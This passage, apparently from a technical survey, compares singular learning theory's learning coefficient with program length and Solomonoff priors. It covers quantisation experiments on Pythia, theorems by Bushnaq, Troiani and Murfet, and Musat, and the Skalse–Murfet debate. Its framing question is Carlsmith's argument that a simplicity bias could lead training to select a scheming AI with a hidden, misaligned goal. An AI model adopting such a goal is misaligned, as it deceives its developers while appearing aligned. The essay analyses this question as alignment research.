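| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 13.6 | 26.9 | 13.3 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.8 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

Lau and colleagues describe the LLC informally as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. Reducing the error from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ takes about 13.3 halvings, which add about 13.3 bits for w₁² + w₂² and a quarter as many for w₁²w₂⁴. For w₁²w₂², they add less than half of 13.3 bits because its multiplicity is 2.

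The reduction in code length can be much larger in a model with more weights. With a million samples, log n is about 13.8. A regular model with 1,000 weights has λ = 500, so stating the hypothesis takes about 6,900 nats. For a singular model with the same number of weights and λ = 60, it takes about 830 nats. Both figures leave out the term that doesn't grow with n.

The coefficient λ also appears in the length of prequential codes. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that two-part codes are generally not the most efficient codes of their kind, and that a prequential code avoids encoding the weights. The sender and receiver both predict each sample from the earlier ones, and the sender encodes it with the predicted probabilities. After k samples, a Bayesian learner's expected excess code length for the next sample is about λ/k nats, which sums to about λ log n over n samples.

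Besides the usual conditions of singular learning theory, the theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible outcomes and that every hypothesis gives each of them at least a fixed positive probability. Urdshals and colleagues assume finitely many outcomes to simplify the exposition. The theorem also assumes independent samples, which they consider a severe weakness for language, although in pretraining one can treat each full-length chunk of text as a single sample. Their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it does not directly cover cases like the system that developers reward for getting gold coins.

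In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) restate the theorem in the same form. The original code needs a new list of hypotheses for each n, so they construct a single program that works for every n.

### How coarsely one can store the weights

Urdshals and colleagues also give a less formal argument about quantisation, which means rounding each weight to one of a limited number of levels. Suppose the levels are a distance h apart. The weights that round to the same values then fill a cell with a volume of about h^d. To keep the excess loss below ε, it is enough for the whole cell around w* to lie within the set of weights with an excess loss below ε. The argument replaces this with the weaker condition that the cell's volume is no larger than that of the set. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives

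h^d ≤ ε^λ

Storing a weight takes about log₂(1/h) bits, so at the coarsest spacing that meets the condition

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and the tolerance ε is 0.001 nats, so log₂(1/ε) is about 10. The rule of λ log₂(1/ε) bits gives about 5 bits per weight for a regular model, where λ is 500, and about 0.6 bits per weight for a model with λ = 60.

Rounding a weight to one of two levels takes a full bit, so 0.6 bits per weight is possible only if the weights share their bits. Volume determines how many bits the weights need in total, but not how to divide them up. For example, if the excess loss is w₁² and ε = 10⁻⁴, the rule gives a spacing of 0.1, but the strip of good weights is only 0.02 wide. Rounding could move w₁ by 0.05, which would raise the loss by 0.0025, or 25 times the tolerance. A better scheme gives w₁ a hundred levels between −1 and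 1 and stores nothing for w₂. This takes 6.6 bits, the same total that the rule gives for two weights.

### The Pythia experiment

The rule still predicts that a network will need finer quantisation as its LLC rises. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared checkpoints (copies saved during training) from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They excluded later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared unstable.

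For each checkpoint, they found the fewest quantisation levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bent at about that point, and other tolerances gave similar results.

To estimate the LLC, they randomly sampled weights near the checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and measured how much higher the average loss was than the checkpoint's. If the sampling density is proportional to exp(−tD(w)) for large t, the volume law implies an average excess loss of about λ/t, so multiplying the measured increase by t gives an estimate of λ.

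Over a large part of training, the number of levels rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC. Straight lines fitted only to checkpoints from this part had an R² of at least 0.98, so they accounted for at least 98% of the variation. For two of the smaller models, with 14 million and 70 million parameters, the fits also left out the checkpoint at step 90,000, because the quantisation method failed on it.

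Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC mostly needed to keep more parameters, but for the largest model this trend levelled off late in training. Adding random noise proportional to each weight's size did more damage at a higher LLC, as expected, while noise of a fixed size gave a less clear pattern. Removing attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

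An R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the LLC and the number of levels rise during training. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gives a similar curve, and almost any quantity that grew steadily during training might have fitted well. The rule also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported fit is for the number of levels itself. The two relationships can look alike over a narrow range.

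The absolute numbers don't fit the rule. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the rule gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds, and an LLC of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion weights gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues describe the estimates for large networks as unrealistic. The theoretically correct value of t made the sampling unstable, and the estimates change with t, so the team compared LLCs only between checkpoints of the same model. The experiment supports a link between the LLC and compressibility within a training run, but it doesn't establish that the estimated LLC gives the actual code length.

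### What the sender and receiver share

In the theorem, the sender and receiver both know the network's architecture and its parameter-function map before any message is sent. So λ log n is the code length needed to pick out a hypothesis that this network can express, and it doesn't include the length needed to describe the network itself. When Troiani and Murfet relate λ to a prior based on program length, describing the network contributes a constant that depends on neither n nor the data.

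Lau and colleagues make the same distinction. They call the LLC a measure of model complexity, because it depends on how a particular model implements a solution, and contrast it with Kolmogorov complexity, which is meant to describe the task itself. Some description lengths for neural networks are closer to Kolmogorov complexity. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* defines such objectives for Transformers. As the limits on the model's resources increase, the minimisers of these objectives compress any dataset as well as possible, up to an additive constant.

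Someone who uses λ in the argument from simplicity can therefore still accept premise 3, that simplicity is description length. But they reject the assumption that the relevant description is the shortest program on a universal machine, whatever network is being trained. Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's goal could save about 50 bits. With a million samples, equal loss and equal constants, a difference in λ of about 2.5 changes the odds as much as those 50 bits do under the Solomonoff prior. But a goal whose program is 50 bits shorter need not have a lower λ, because λ depends on how the network implements each goal. For example, having some parts of the network correct errors made by others can increase the volume even though it makes the program longer.

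## From priors over programs to priors over weights

The Solomonoff prior favours short programs, while a uniform prior over weights favours solutions that fill a large volume. Several researchers suspect that these are the same preference in two settings, because a short program also fills a large volume in a space of long bit strings. If they are right, replacing program length with the learning coefficient might barely change the argument about goals.

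### The padding argument

Suppose a machine reads a program from a string of 30 random bits and ignores everything after the program's end. It runs a particular 10-bit program if the first 10 bits match that program. The other 20 bits can take any values, so 2^20 strings, or about a million, make the machine run it. A 20-bit program leaves only 10 bits free, so only 2^10 = 1,024 strings make the machine run it. If all strings are equally probable, the shorter program is 1,024 times as probable as the longer one.

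The Solomonoff prior gives the same odds, since 2^(−10) is 1,024 times 2^(−20). The ratio doesn't depend on the length of the strings, so it would also be 1,024 for strings of a thousand bits. The bias towards short programs appears even though the uniform prior treats all strings alike. Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry explain in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* that one can define the Solomonoff prior by taking a uniform distribution over all programs of a fixed length and letting that length go to infinity.

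Lucius applies the argument to neural networks. If a network can roughly substitute for a universal machine with limited resources, its weight settings act as programs. A simple solution leaves many weights free, just as a short program leaves many bits free, so a uniform prior over weights would favour simple solutions exponentially. He calls this story oversimplified. Kaarel objects that a network resembles a Boolean circuit, a fixed wiring of simple operations, more than a program. A function with a short program may need a large circuit if the program runs for a long time, and Kaarel knows of no proof that a uniform prior over circuits up to a certain size favours simple ones in the same way. Dmitry mainly objects that gradient descent cannot find many of the solutions this prior favours, which is a problem if the story is meant to explain training.

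Lucius and colleagues also credit an earlier version of the argument to Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, who showed that for a Turing machine with read errors, the learning coefficient is, in a sense, a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity.

### Whether the Solomonoff prior counts simplicity twice

A 1,000-bit program has almost 2^1000 versions that are 2,000 bits long, because one can add about 1,000 arbitrary bits of code that never runs. Shorter programs have more of these padded versions, so it may seem odd that the Solomonoff prior also gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), a point raised by a participant in the online discussion *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*

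One reply was that programmers can add the same dead code to a longer program, so the odds between the two programs stay the same. Another was that the padded versions have very low weights. If it takes g bits to mark a block as dead code, each padded version has a weight of about 2^(−2000−g). The total weight of all 2^1000 versions is then about 2^(−1000−g), which for g = 10 adds only 0.1% to the weight of the original program. A third participant pointed out that the number of programs grows exponentially with length, so any probability distribution over them has to fall at least exponentially. The prior therefore doesn't count simplicity twice.

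The questioner still had a point about networks. A uniform prior over all programs below some enormous length would behave almost exactly like the Solomonoff prior. A network has a fixed number of weights, so a uniform prior over them is closer to this uniform prior over programs than to a prior that explicitly penalises length.

There is another apparent difference between volume and program length. The volume of a solution includes every way of implementing it, whereas Kolmogorov complexity considers only the shortest program. Soares, in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, recommends a measure that includes every program for a function f:

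−log₂ (sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p that compute f)

The Solomonoff prior halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length, so two 17-bit programs have the same total weight as one 16-bit program. Suppose one 4-bit program predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs predict a 1. The shortest program predicts 0, but the Solomonoff prior gives more weight to 1, because 3/32 is more than 2/32. Specialists already knew this, and commenters noted that for finite objects, the length of the shortest program and the negative log of the total weight differ by at most a constant that depends on the programming language. Counting all implementations therefore brings program length closer to volume, and changes the measured complexity by at most that constant.

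### Bushnaq's bound

Lucius Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, turned part of his informal story into a theorem. A Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a bounded region of weight space. It receives inputs one at a time, predicts a binary label for each, then sees the correct label and updates. Its total error is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels. For any number n of labels, any setting w of the weights and any tolerance ε, the expected total error satisfies

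error of the learner ≤ error of w + nε + log₂(V_prior / V_match)

V_prior is the volume of the whole region. V_match is the volume of the weights whose log probabilities are within ε of those of w for every possible input and label.

The proof takes three steps.

1. The probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence of labels is the average, over the prior, of the probabilities that individual weight settings give to it.
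2. Leaving out all the weights that do not match w can only lower this average.
3. Each matching setting gives the sequence at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w gives it. So the learner's probability is at least V_match/V_prior × 2^(−nε) times that of w, and taking −log₂ yields the bound.

A learner that uses the Solomonoff prior has a bound of the same form. Its total error is at most the total error of any program plus that program's length. In the bound for networks, the log ratio of volumes replaces program length.

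Suppose w has an error of 0.1 bits per label, and the log ratio is 1,000 bits at ε = 0.001 and grows by 50 bits each time ε halves. With 100,000 labels, the bound is 10,000 + 100 + 1,000 = 11,100 bits. Halving ε ten times would reduce the middle term to 0.1 but raise the last to 1,500, worsening the bound to about 11,500 bits. With a million labels, the smaller tolerance is better, at about 101,500 bits instead of 102,000. The best tolerance shrinks as the amount of data grows, so singular learning theory, which studies the limit of large n, uses a tolerance of about 1/n.

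The proof never averages over inputs, so it doesn't require the samples to be independent. The bound holds at every n for any sequence of inputs, even if their distribution changes halfway through. In exchange, the weights in V_match have to agree with w on all inputs. *From SLT to AIT* gives the example of a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then classifies animals indoors. Some weights may agree with w on the outdoor pictures but not on the indoor ones. The learning coefficient counts them as nearly optimal, because their excess loss on the training distribution is small. They would be no help indoors, so Bushnaq's volume excludes them. If some inputs will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, one can drop them from the requirement, which may enlarge V_match and tighten the bound.

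Bushnaq leaves open whether V_match also follows a power law for small ε. He expects its exponent, if it has one, to be larger than λ, since agreeing everywhere is harder than agreeing on average. Even in a regular model, the bound is looser than the free energy formula. Small changes in the weights shift the log probabilities to first order, so matching them to within ε confines each of the d weights to an interval of width proportional to ε. At a tolerance of 1/n, the log ratio is about d log n, twice the penalty in the free energy formula.

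The bound doesn't determine which goal a system would learn. Suppose we treat the two goals in Carlsmith's gold-coin example as predictors, and the log ratio for the correct one is 1,000 bits. The learner could still follow the wrong goal when it sees its first gold star. The bound only limits the learner's total error, including the error it accumulates while learning from its mistakes. A network that stops learning after training can't correct its mistakes this way.

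### Two conjectures about translation

Bushnaq states two conjectures about how closely a prior over weights resembles a prior over programs. Both concern universal machines with limited time and memory.

According to Conjecture 1, a learner over programs can do almost as well as any setting w of a network's weights. Its extra error is at most the sum of the log ratio for w, the tolerance term, and the length of a program that describes the network's architecture. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a universal machine with enough resources can simulate any network to any precision.

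Conjecture 2 is the converse, that a learner over weights would do almost as well as any program. Its extra error would be at most the program's length plus a term for building the universal machine inside the network. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials acts much like a prior over programs.

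Bushnaq had hoped to prove Conjecture 2 for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since these can simulate a universal machine. He planned to store each bit of the program in one neuron. A short program leaves many neurons unused, and they have to stay off so that they don't disturb the computation. A strongly negative bias keeps a neuron off and lets its other weights vary over a wide range, but the bias itself can't vary as freely. Because of this constraint, which the unused bits in the padding argument don't have, his attempts kept producing bounds in which the program's length is multiplied by a factor above 1. If that factor were 2 and the bound were tight, a program 10 bits shorter would be about a million times as probable, instead of about a thousand times.

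If both conjectures were true, switching from programs to networks would be almost like switching from one programming language to another. We still wouldn't know how two particular goals rank, because building a universal machine inside a network could easily take more than the 50 bits in Carlsmith's estimate.

### A sampler inside the Solomonoff distribution

Troiani and Murfet prove a link in one direction. They use the Solomonoff distribution M, where M(z) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with z when its input is an endless tape of random bits. After the machine reads a program's code, the program can use the remaining bits on the tape as coin flips. They construct a program, which they call a sampler, that uses these coin flips to draw weights from a network's prior and then draws data from the network with those weights.

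No program can draw a real number exactly in finite time, so the sampler narrows down the weights gradually.

1. It starts with a box that contains the whole weight space.
2. Before output number t, it checks whether the box is small enough. The log probability of any output, for any weights in the box, must be within 1/t² nats of its value at the centre. If the box is too large, the sampler halves it along every axis, picks one of the pieces with a probability proportional to its prior mass, and checks again.
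3. It draws output t using the weights at the centre of the box, then moves on to the next output with the same box.

In their example, a model has two weights between 0 and 1, and outputs a 1 with probability (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16. The box has sides of length 1 for the first output, 1/2 for the second, and 1/8 for the third and fourth.

Because the boxes shrink, the total rounding error in the log probability is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64 nats, whereas with boxes of a fixed size it could grow in proportion to n. The probability that the sampler produces a given dataset is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of Z_n, the probability the Bayesian model assigns to that dataset. This holds for datasets of every size, and the sampler can be built without knowing the data or n.

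Since the sampler is one of the programs that the universal machine can run, M(data) is at least 2^(−length of the sampler) times the probability that the sampler produces the data. Together with Watanabe's formula for the free energy, this gives

−log M(data) ≤ nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that does not grow with n

The last term includes the length of the sampler.

Besides the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, the proof assumes that there are finitely many possible outputs, that each has at least a fixed positive probability, and that these probabilities do not change too fast as the weights change. There must also be programs that compute the probabilities and the prior mass of any box in weight space.

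The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it relates the two notions of simplicity but does not show that they are the same. Other programs may give the data a much higher probability than the sampler does. For example, a model whose single weight is a coin's probability of heads, between 0.1 and 0.9, is regular, so λ = 1/2. If the coin is fair, the sampler's code for n = 1,000,000 flips is longer than the ideal code by about ½ log n, or 6.9 nats, apart from the constant. But a very short program that copies random bits from the tape to the output gives every sequence exactly the probability that a fair coin does, so its excess code length is the same constant at every n.

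The copying program has this advantage because the correct weight, 1/2, has a short description. If the weight were a number with no short description, a program would have to specify more and more of its digits as n grew. So λ log n is the description length needed to locate a solution by its volume. The Solomonoff distribution also gives more probability to a solution that has a shorter description, which a uniform prior over weights can't do. If the weights that produce goal A occupy a small region that happens to have a short description, the Solomonoff distribution could favour A while the network's prior favours B.

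### The smallest network that computes a function

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a closer match with program length, but for the size of the weights instead of their volume. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which repeatedly apply the same block of layers to a text that grows by one symbol at each step. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed number δ and stay below a fixed maximum. With enough steps, these networks can simulate any Turing machine.

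Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of |w_i/δ|^p over the weights of a network that computes the function f, for a fixed p of at least 1. A weight of size δ adds 1 to the sum and a larger weight adds more, so N(f) is roughly the number of non-zero weights that f requires. The theorem states that

N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) goes to infinity.

Musat shows that N(f) cannot be much smaller by converting a network into a program that lists its non-zero weights. A list of N weights takes about log₂ N bits for each weight's position and comparatively few for the values. He then converts a program into a network to show that N(f) need not be much larger. He encodes the program's bits in the positions of the non-zero weights in a large matrix and adds a fixed circuit that reads the matrix and runs the program. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, each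 storing about 20 bits through its position.

The result is relevant to weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights. Musat shows that with the right penalty strength, the network with the lowest penalised loss compresses the data as well as the best two-part code based on Kolmogorov complexity, to leading order as the task becomes more complex. This applies to the global optimum, which training may not reach.

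The theorem is not a result about λ, because a network of a given size on Musat's grid has only finitely many weight settings. Once ε is smaller than the lowest non-zero excess loss, only the best settings remain, so their share of the grid stops shrinking and the exponent is zero. The odds between two equally good solutions then stay the same as n grows, as they do under the Solomonoff prior. Real networks also store their weights with finite precision, so λ can describe them only at tolerances coarse enough that the grid doesn't matter.

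Musat also asks whether a prior over weights could match the Solomonoff prior, and gets partly negative results. Suppose we draw all the weights independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights goes to infinity, networks with small weight norms become vanishingly rare. If that number stays finite, almost all of the networks never produce any output. Musat leaves open whether priors with infinitely many non-zero weights might still favour short programs in some other way.

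Even for the smallest networks, the theorem is too coarse to compare similar goals. It guarantees only that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. If two functions have complexities of 1,000,000 and 1,000,050 bits, an error of 0.01% could reverse their order.

### Solomonoff induction as a benchmark

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, September 2026) gives a reason to expect that general-purpose learners favour short programs. Its theorem is about a Solomonoff learner that can look things up in a store of background information. On any data, this learner's total log loss exceeds that of any other predictor by at most the information about the data that the other predictor's code contains and the store lacks, plus a constant that depends only on the universal machine.

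Only information about the data counts toward the bound, so the bound can be small even when the predictor is infinitely long. For example, including an endless supply of random bits makes a predictor's code infinitely long, but these bits contain almost no information about the data.

The background information also changes which descriptions are short. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who owns a copy needs only the title to find it. The background information could include the weights of a pretrained network, so that a goal is simple if it is easy to specify in terms of what the network already represents. Carlsmith's estimate already measures the simplicity of goals this way.

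The theorem proves nothing about neural networks, and no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Ebtekar and colleagues draw their evidence that networks resemble it from other work, including a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues. The proof shows that functions a much narrower network could also compute fill a disproportionately large part of a wide feedforward network's weight space. Narrow networks are related to small circuits, but Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs. Conjecture 2 would establish that it does, for the architectures where the conjecture holds.

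### Programs inside trained networks

Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* starts from the networks that training produces. Furman, a co-author of the paper by Lau and colleagues that defined the LLC, hypothesizes that deep learning works because it is a tractable form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces, each of which uses only a few inputs.

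His main evidence comes from researchers who have reverse-engineered trained networks. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 from a fraction of the possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the others, but much later in training it began to get the others right too. By then its weights placed the numbers on a circle and added them by adding angles. Memorising the pairs and adding angles both fit the training data almost perfectly, as premise 1 of the argument from simplicity requires. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a neuron that detects cars takes its input from neurons that detect wheels, windows and car bodies.

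Furman grants that such cases don't show that networks always learn programs or consistently prefer simple ones. He attributes the change in the addition experiment to weight decay, and it's unclear how far that explanation generalises.

The hypothesis does help show what each measure applies to. Furman distinguishes the weights, the program they implement, and the function that program computes. A lookup table of sums modulo 113 and the method of adding angles are different programs for the same function. They have the same Kolmogorov complexity, because it is a property of the function, but their LLCs can differ. Furman considers the program more relevant to training than the function, because gradient descent responds only to the current weights and those nearby.

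However, nobody has precisely defined the program that a setting of the weights implements. The weights can change continuously from implementing program A to implementing program B, with no obvious boundary between them. Furman suggests that degeneracy may help to define such a boundary. For example, a network with a neuron that never fires behaves like a smaller network, so the effective size of the program can vary across weight space. Until someone defines this program precisely, a learned solution has an LLC but no program length of its own to compare it with.

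## Dependence on the architecture and the data

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, λ depends on the network and the training data. So the same goals will be simple by both measures only if solutions with a low λ tend to compute functions with short descriptions. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that nothing in the theory guarantees this.

### Skalse's objection

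Skalse is an AI safety researcher who had earlier co-written a paper on why neural networks generalise. His argument has three premises.

1. To understand how a learning machine generalises, one has to understand its inductive bias, meaning which of the functions that fit the data it tends to learn.
2. The inductive bias of a Bayesian learner comes from its prior over weights and its parameter-function map.
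3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.
4. So the theory cannot explain generalisation.

The first premise is a standard lesson of machine learning. Sterkenburg writes that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and hurt in others. The second premise follows from Bayes' rule, because the prior over weights and the map from weights to functions together determine the prior over functions.

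The third premise is the weak one. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from weights to predictions, and that Skalse's own counterexample works only because λ depends on the map. Foré is right about the value of λ. But Watanabe's theorems hold for any map that meets their conditions, so they can't show which functions will have a low λ in a given network. Skalse's point about the prior is better supported, since any prior that is positive at the best weights gives the same λ.

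The conclusion is too broad. Foré pointed out that the theory does predict a Bayesian learner's expected error, which is about λ/n. The learner will therefore do well if λ is low for the true function, but this result doesn't establish whether λ is low for the functions that matter in practice. For the argument about goals, the important part of the objection is the narrower point that a function with a low λ need not be simple.

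### The 15-weight polynomial

Skalse's example is a machine with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = w₁x⁴ + w₂w₃x³ + w₄w₅w₆x² + w₇w₈w₉w₁₀x + w₁₁w₁₂w₁₃w₁₄w₁₅

Skalse supposes a single training example, with input 1 and correct output 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. He says that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the weights around it can move in more directions without changing the function, even though the constant function 1 is intuitively the simplest.

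Suppose the training inputs include at least five different values, which is enough to determine all five coefficients. The excess loss then lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) lists the rule that replacing the loss with such a sum leaves λ and m unchanged. Each coefficient depends on its own group of weights, so λ is the sum of the learning coefficients for the individual squared errors.

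If the correct value of a coefficient is not zero, the weights that produce it form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically on either side, which contributes 1/2 to λ. If the correct value is zero, the loss is the square of a product of k weights. Each weight alone would give 1/2, so the rule for products also gives 1/2, with a multiplicity of k. Each of the five coefficients therefore contributes 1/2, and λ is 5/2 whatever the target.

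The multiplicities do differ. When losses on separate weights are added, the exponents of the logarithm also add, so m − 1 for the whole machine is the sum of m − 1 over its coefficients.

| Target function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |

So the machine does favour x⁴ over the constant, but only through the multiplicity. (In the first version of the essay the weights were the other way round, with w₁ as the constant term. A commenter noticed, and Skalse corrected it. In that version the multiplicity favours the constant function.)

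Skalse's reasoning about directions goes wrong in the same way as the counts of flat directions for w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴. At the most degenerate weights that compute x⁴, the loss has no curvature in 14 of the 15 directions, compared with 13 for the constant function. Counting the curved directions would give λ = 1/2 for x⁴ and λ = 1 for the constant function, but λ is 5/2 for both.

The difference of four in m contributes a factor of (log n)⁴, which is about 36,000 for a million samples. The constants make the actual factor much smaller. With the same number of samples, it is about 120 if every weight is uniform between −2 and 2 and the excess loss equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients.

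With the single training example that Skalse uses, the five functions have the same multiplicity m as well as the same λ, so neither can be used to tell them apart. The only requirement is that the five coefficients add up to 1. For any values of the other 14 weights, exactly one value of w₁ achieves this, so the best weights form a smooth surface, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere on it.

The machine still favors x⁴ over the constant function. With the same uniform prior, weights whose coefficients all lie within 0.001 of those of x⁴ are again about 120 times as probable as weights equally close to the constant function. Skalse was right about this bias toward the more complex function, but it comes from the prior probability of the functions, and λ doesn't measure it.

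### A machine with a lower λ for the longer formula

A smaller machine does make his point with λ itself:

f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x⁴

Suppose again that the inputs determine both coefficients. If the correct function is zero, the best weights are a = 0 and b = −1. Near b = −1, a small change in b changes the second coefficient in proportion, so the model is regular there and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the correct function is x⁴, the best weights are a = 0 and b = 0. The second coefficient is then off by b³, which adds b⁶ to the loss. A single weight with loss b⁶ has λ = 1/6, so the model has λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

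The zero function is simpler than x⁴ by any ordinary standard, yet it has the higher λ on this machine. With a million samples, the difference of 1/3 makes the volume of parameters that closely fit the zero function smaller than the volume for x⁴ by a factor of n^(1/3) = 100, ignoring constants. The two values of λ belong to different training data, because no data that determine both coefficients can fit both functions. The factor therefore compares learning the zero function from one dataset with learning x⁴ from another.

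If the same machine is instead trained on the single input 0, with correct output 0, both functions fit. The loss is a², so b has no effect on it, and λ is 1/2 at every solution. The weights that compute x⁴ now have a lower λ than before, although neither they nor the function has changed. As in premise 1 of the argument about goals, the two functions agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Because λ is the same for both, it gives no reason to expect one over the other, even though values of b within 0.001 of the right coefficient for x⁴ fill about 300 times as much of the line as those for the zero function.

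Other architectures favour the shorter formula. Graziani considers a network with one hidden neuron that computes b·aʳxʳ, where r is at least 2. λ is 1/(2r) for the zero function and 1/2 for every other function the network can compute. With r = 3 the difference is again 1/3, but the factor of 100 now favours the zero function.

### Murfet's reply

In the discussion below Skalse's essay, Murfet agreed that such machines can exist but denied that they count against the theory. Like Lau and colleagues, he treated λ as a complexity relative to a given model. He wrote that Kolmogorov complexity is a kind of absolute measure, because it is the information needed to specify a machine on the tape of a universal machine. The learning coefficient, in his account, is the information needed, per sample, to refine weights that are already almost right.

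By the volume law, reducing the excess loss from below 1/n to below 1/(n+1) takes about λ/n extra nats of information. Murfet stressed that this concerns small scales, whereas the size of the region a solution occupies affects only the constant term of the free energy. One can easily imagine a machine in which refining weights takes a lot of information near the zero function and little near x².

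Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how models with far more weights than data can generalise at all, when the classical penalty of (d/2) log n suggests they shouldn't. He thought singular learning theory comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the limit of infinite data and about whether real training resembles Bayesian updating. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. He said the existing results are "far from resolving" this, because nobody knows what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models. The theory reduces the second question to why networks have a low λ, a low loss and a low singular fluctuation on such data.

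Skalse said his criticism was exactly that the second question had not been answered. He granted that the reduction is relevant and non-trivial, that his polynomial was pathological, and that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. Murfet accepted that popular accounts of the theory had misled people. He had met researchers who believed the theory had settled the second question.

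By the end they disagreed about very little of the mathematics. But they both expect λ to correlate with simplicity, which is an empirical guess about neural networks. Even a genuine correlation would not be enough for the argument about goals, because that argument compares two particular goals, which may differ in complexity by as little as Carlsmith's 50 bits.

### Whether a constant bounds the difference

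A defender of λ can reply that program length is relative too, since it depends on the choice of universal machine. Jesse Hoogland, another researcher in singular learning theory, compared the choice of architecture to this choice in the same discussion, and argued that what matters is how the complexities of different solutions compare within one architecture. He conjectured that something like the invariance theorem might hold, so that the learning coefficients of the same data in two architectures would differ by at most a bounded amount, perhaps after rescaling.

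Skalse answered that a bound holds trivially, since λ has a minimum and a maximum in any given architecture. In a network with d weights, λ lies between 0 and d/2 if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. With a million weights, this allows a difference of up to 500,000, which is too large for the bound to help in comparing two goals.

A useful bound on how much λ can change between architectures would have to be independent of network size, but a simple example rules out such a bound. Suppose two machines each combine 1,000 fixed features, with a separate weight b for each feature. The feature's coefficient is b³ in the first machine and 1 + b³ in the second. If all the correct coefficients are 0, each one contributes 1/6 to λ in the first machine and 1/2 in the second, so λ is about 167 in the first and 500 in the second. If all the correct coefficients are 1, the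 two values swap. Changing the machine therefore reverses which of the two functions has the lower λ, and the difference is about 333 in each machine.

The program that converts between the machines only has to add 1 to every coefficient, which takes a few dozen bits at most. The difference in λ contributes about 6,600 bits at a million samples, and this contribution grows with log n. The invariance theorem limits the effect of changing the universal machine on the odds between two hypotheses to a fixed factor, however much data arrives, but a change of architecture can alter those odds by a factor of n^Δλ, which grows without limit as n increases.

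This is consistent with the result of Lau and colleagues that λ is unchanged by a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. The map from b to b³ is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero, so the result doesn't cover this map. Reparametrisations of this kind create and remove degeneracy. Bushnaq's second conjecture would limit how far a prior over weights can differ from a prior over programs, for architectures that satisfy the conjecture.

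### Degeneracy in actual networks

If λ depends this much on the architecture, the architectures people use matter more than what is possible in principle. Hoogland called Skalse's polynomial pathological because its symmetries are global. Doubling w₂ and halving w₃ leaves the function unchanged, whatever that function is, so this freedom doesn't favour any function. That fits the calculation above, where λ was 5/2 for every target.

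Neural networks also have local symmetries, which exist only at some functions. Hoogland's example is a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. With one input, the network computes a line made of straight pieces, and each unit puts a kink somewhere along the line. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears, and its position can then move along the straight stretch as far as the next kink without changing the function. A function with fewer kinks than the network has units leaves more of this freedom. Hoogland expects simple functions in general to do so too. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but repeated that other parametrisations would break the link.

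Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* for fully connected networks whose units raise their input to a fixed power r. They studied critical points, the weights at which small changes can move the function in fewer independent directions than usual. If r is large enough, the critical points are exactly the subnetworks, the weights at which at least one neuron could be removed without changing the function. Such a neuron is either inactive, because all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero, or redundant, because its incoming weights are proportional to those of another neuron in its layer.

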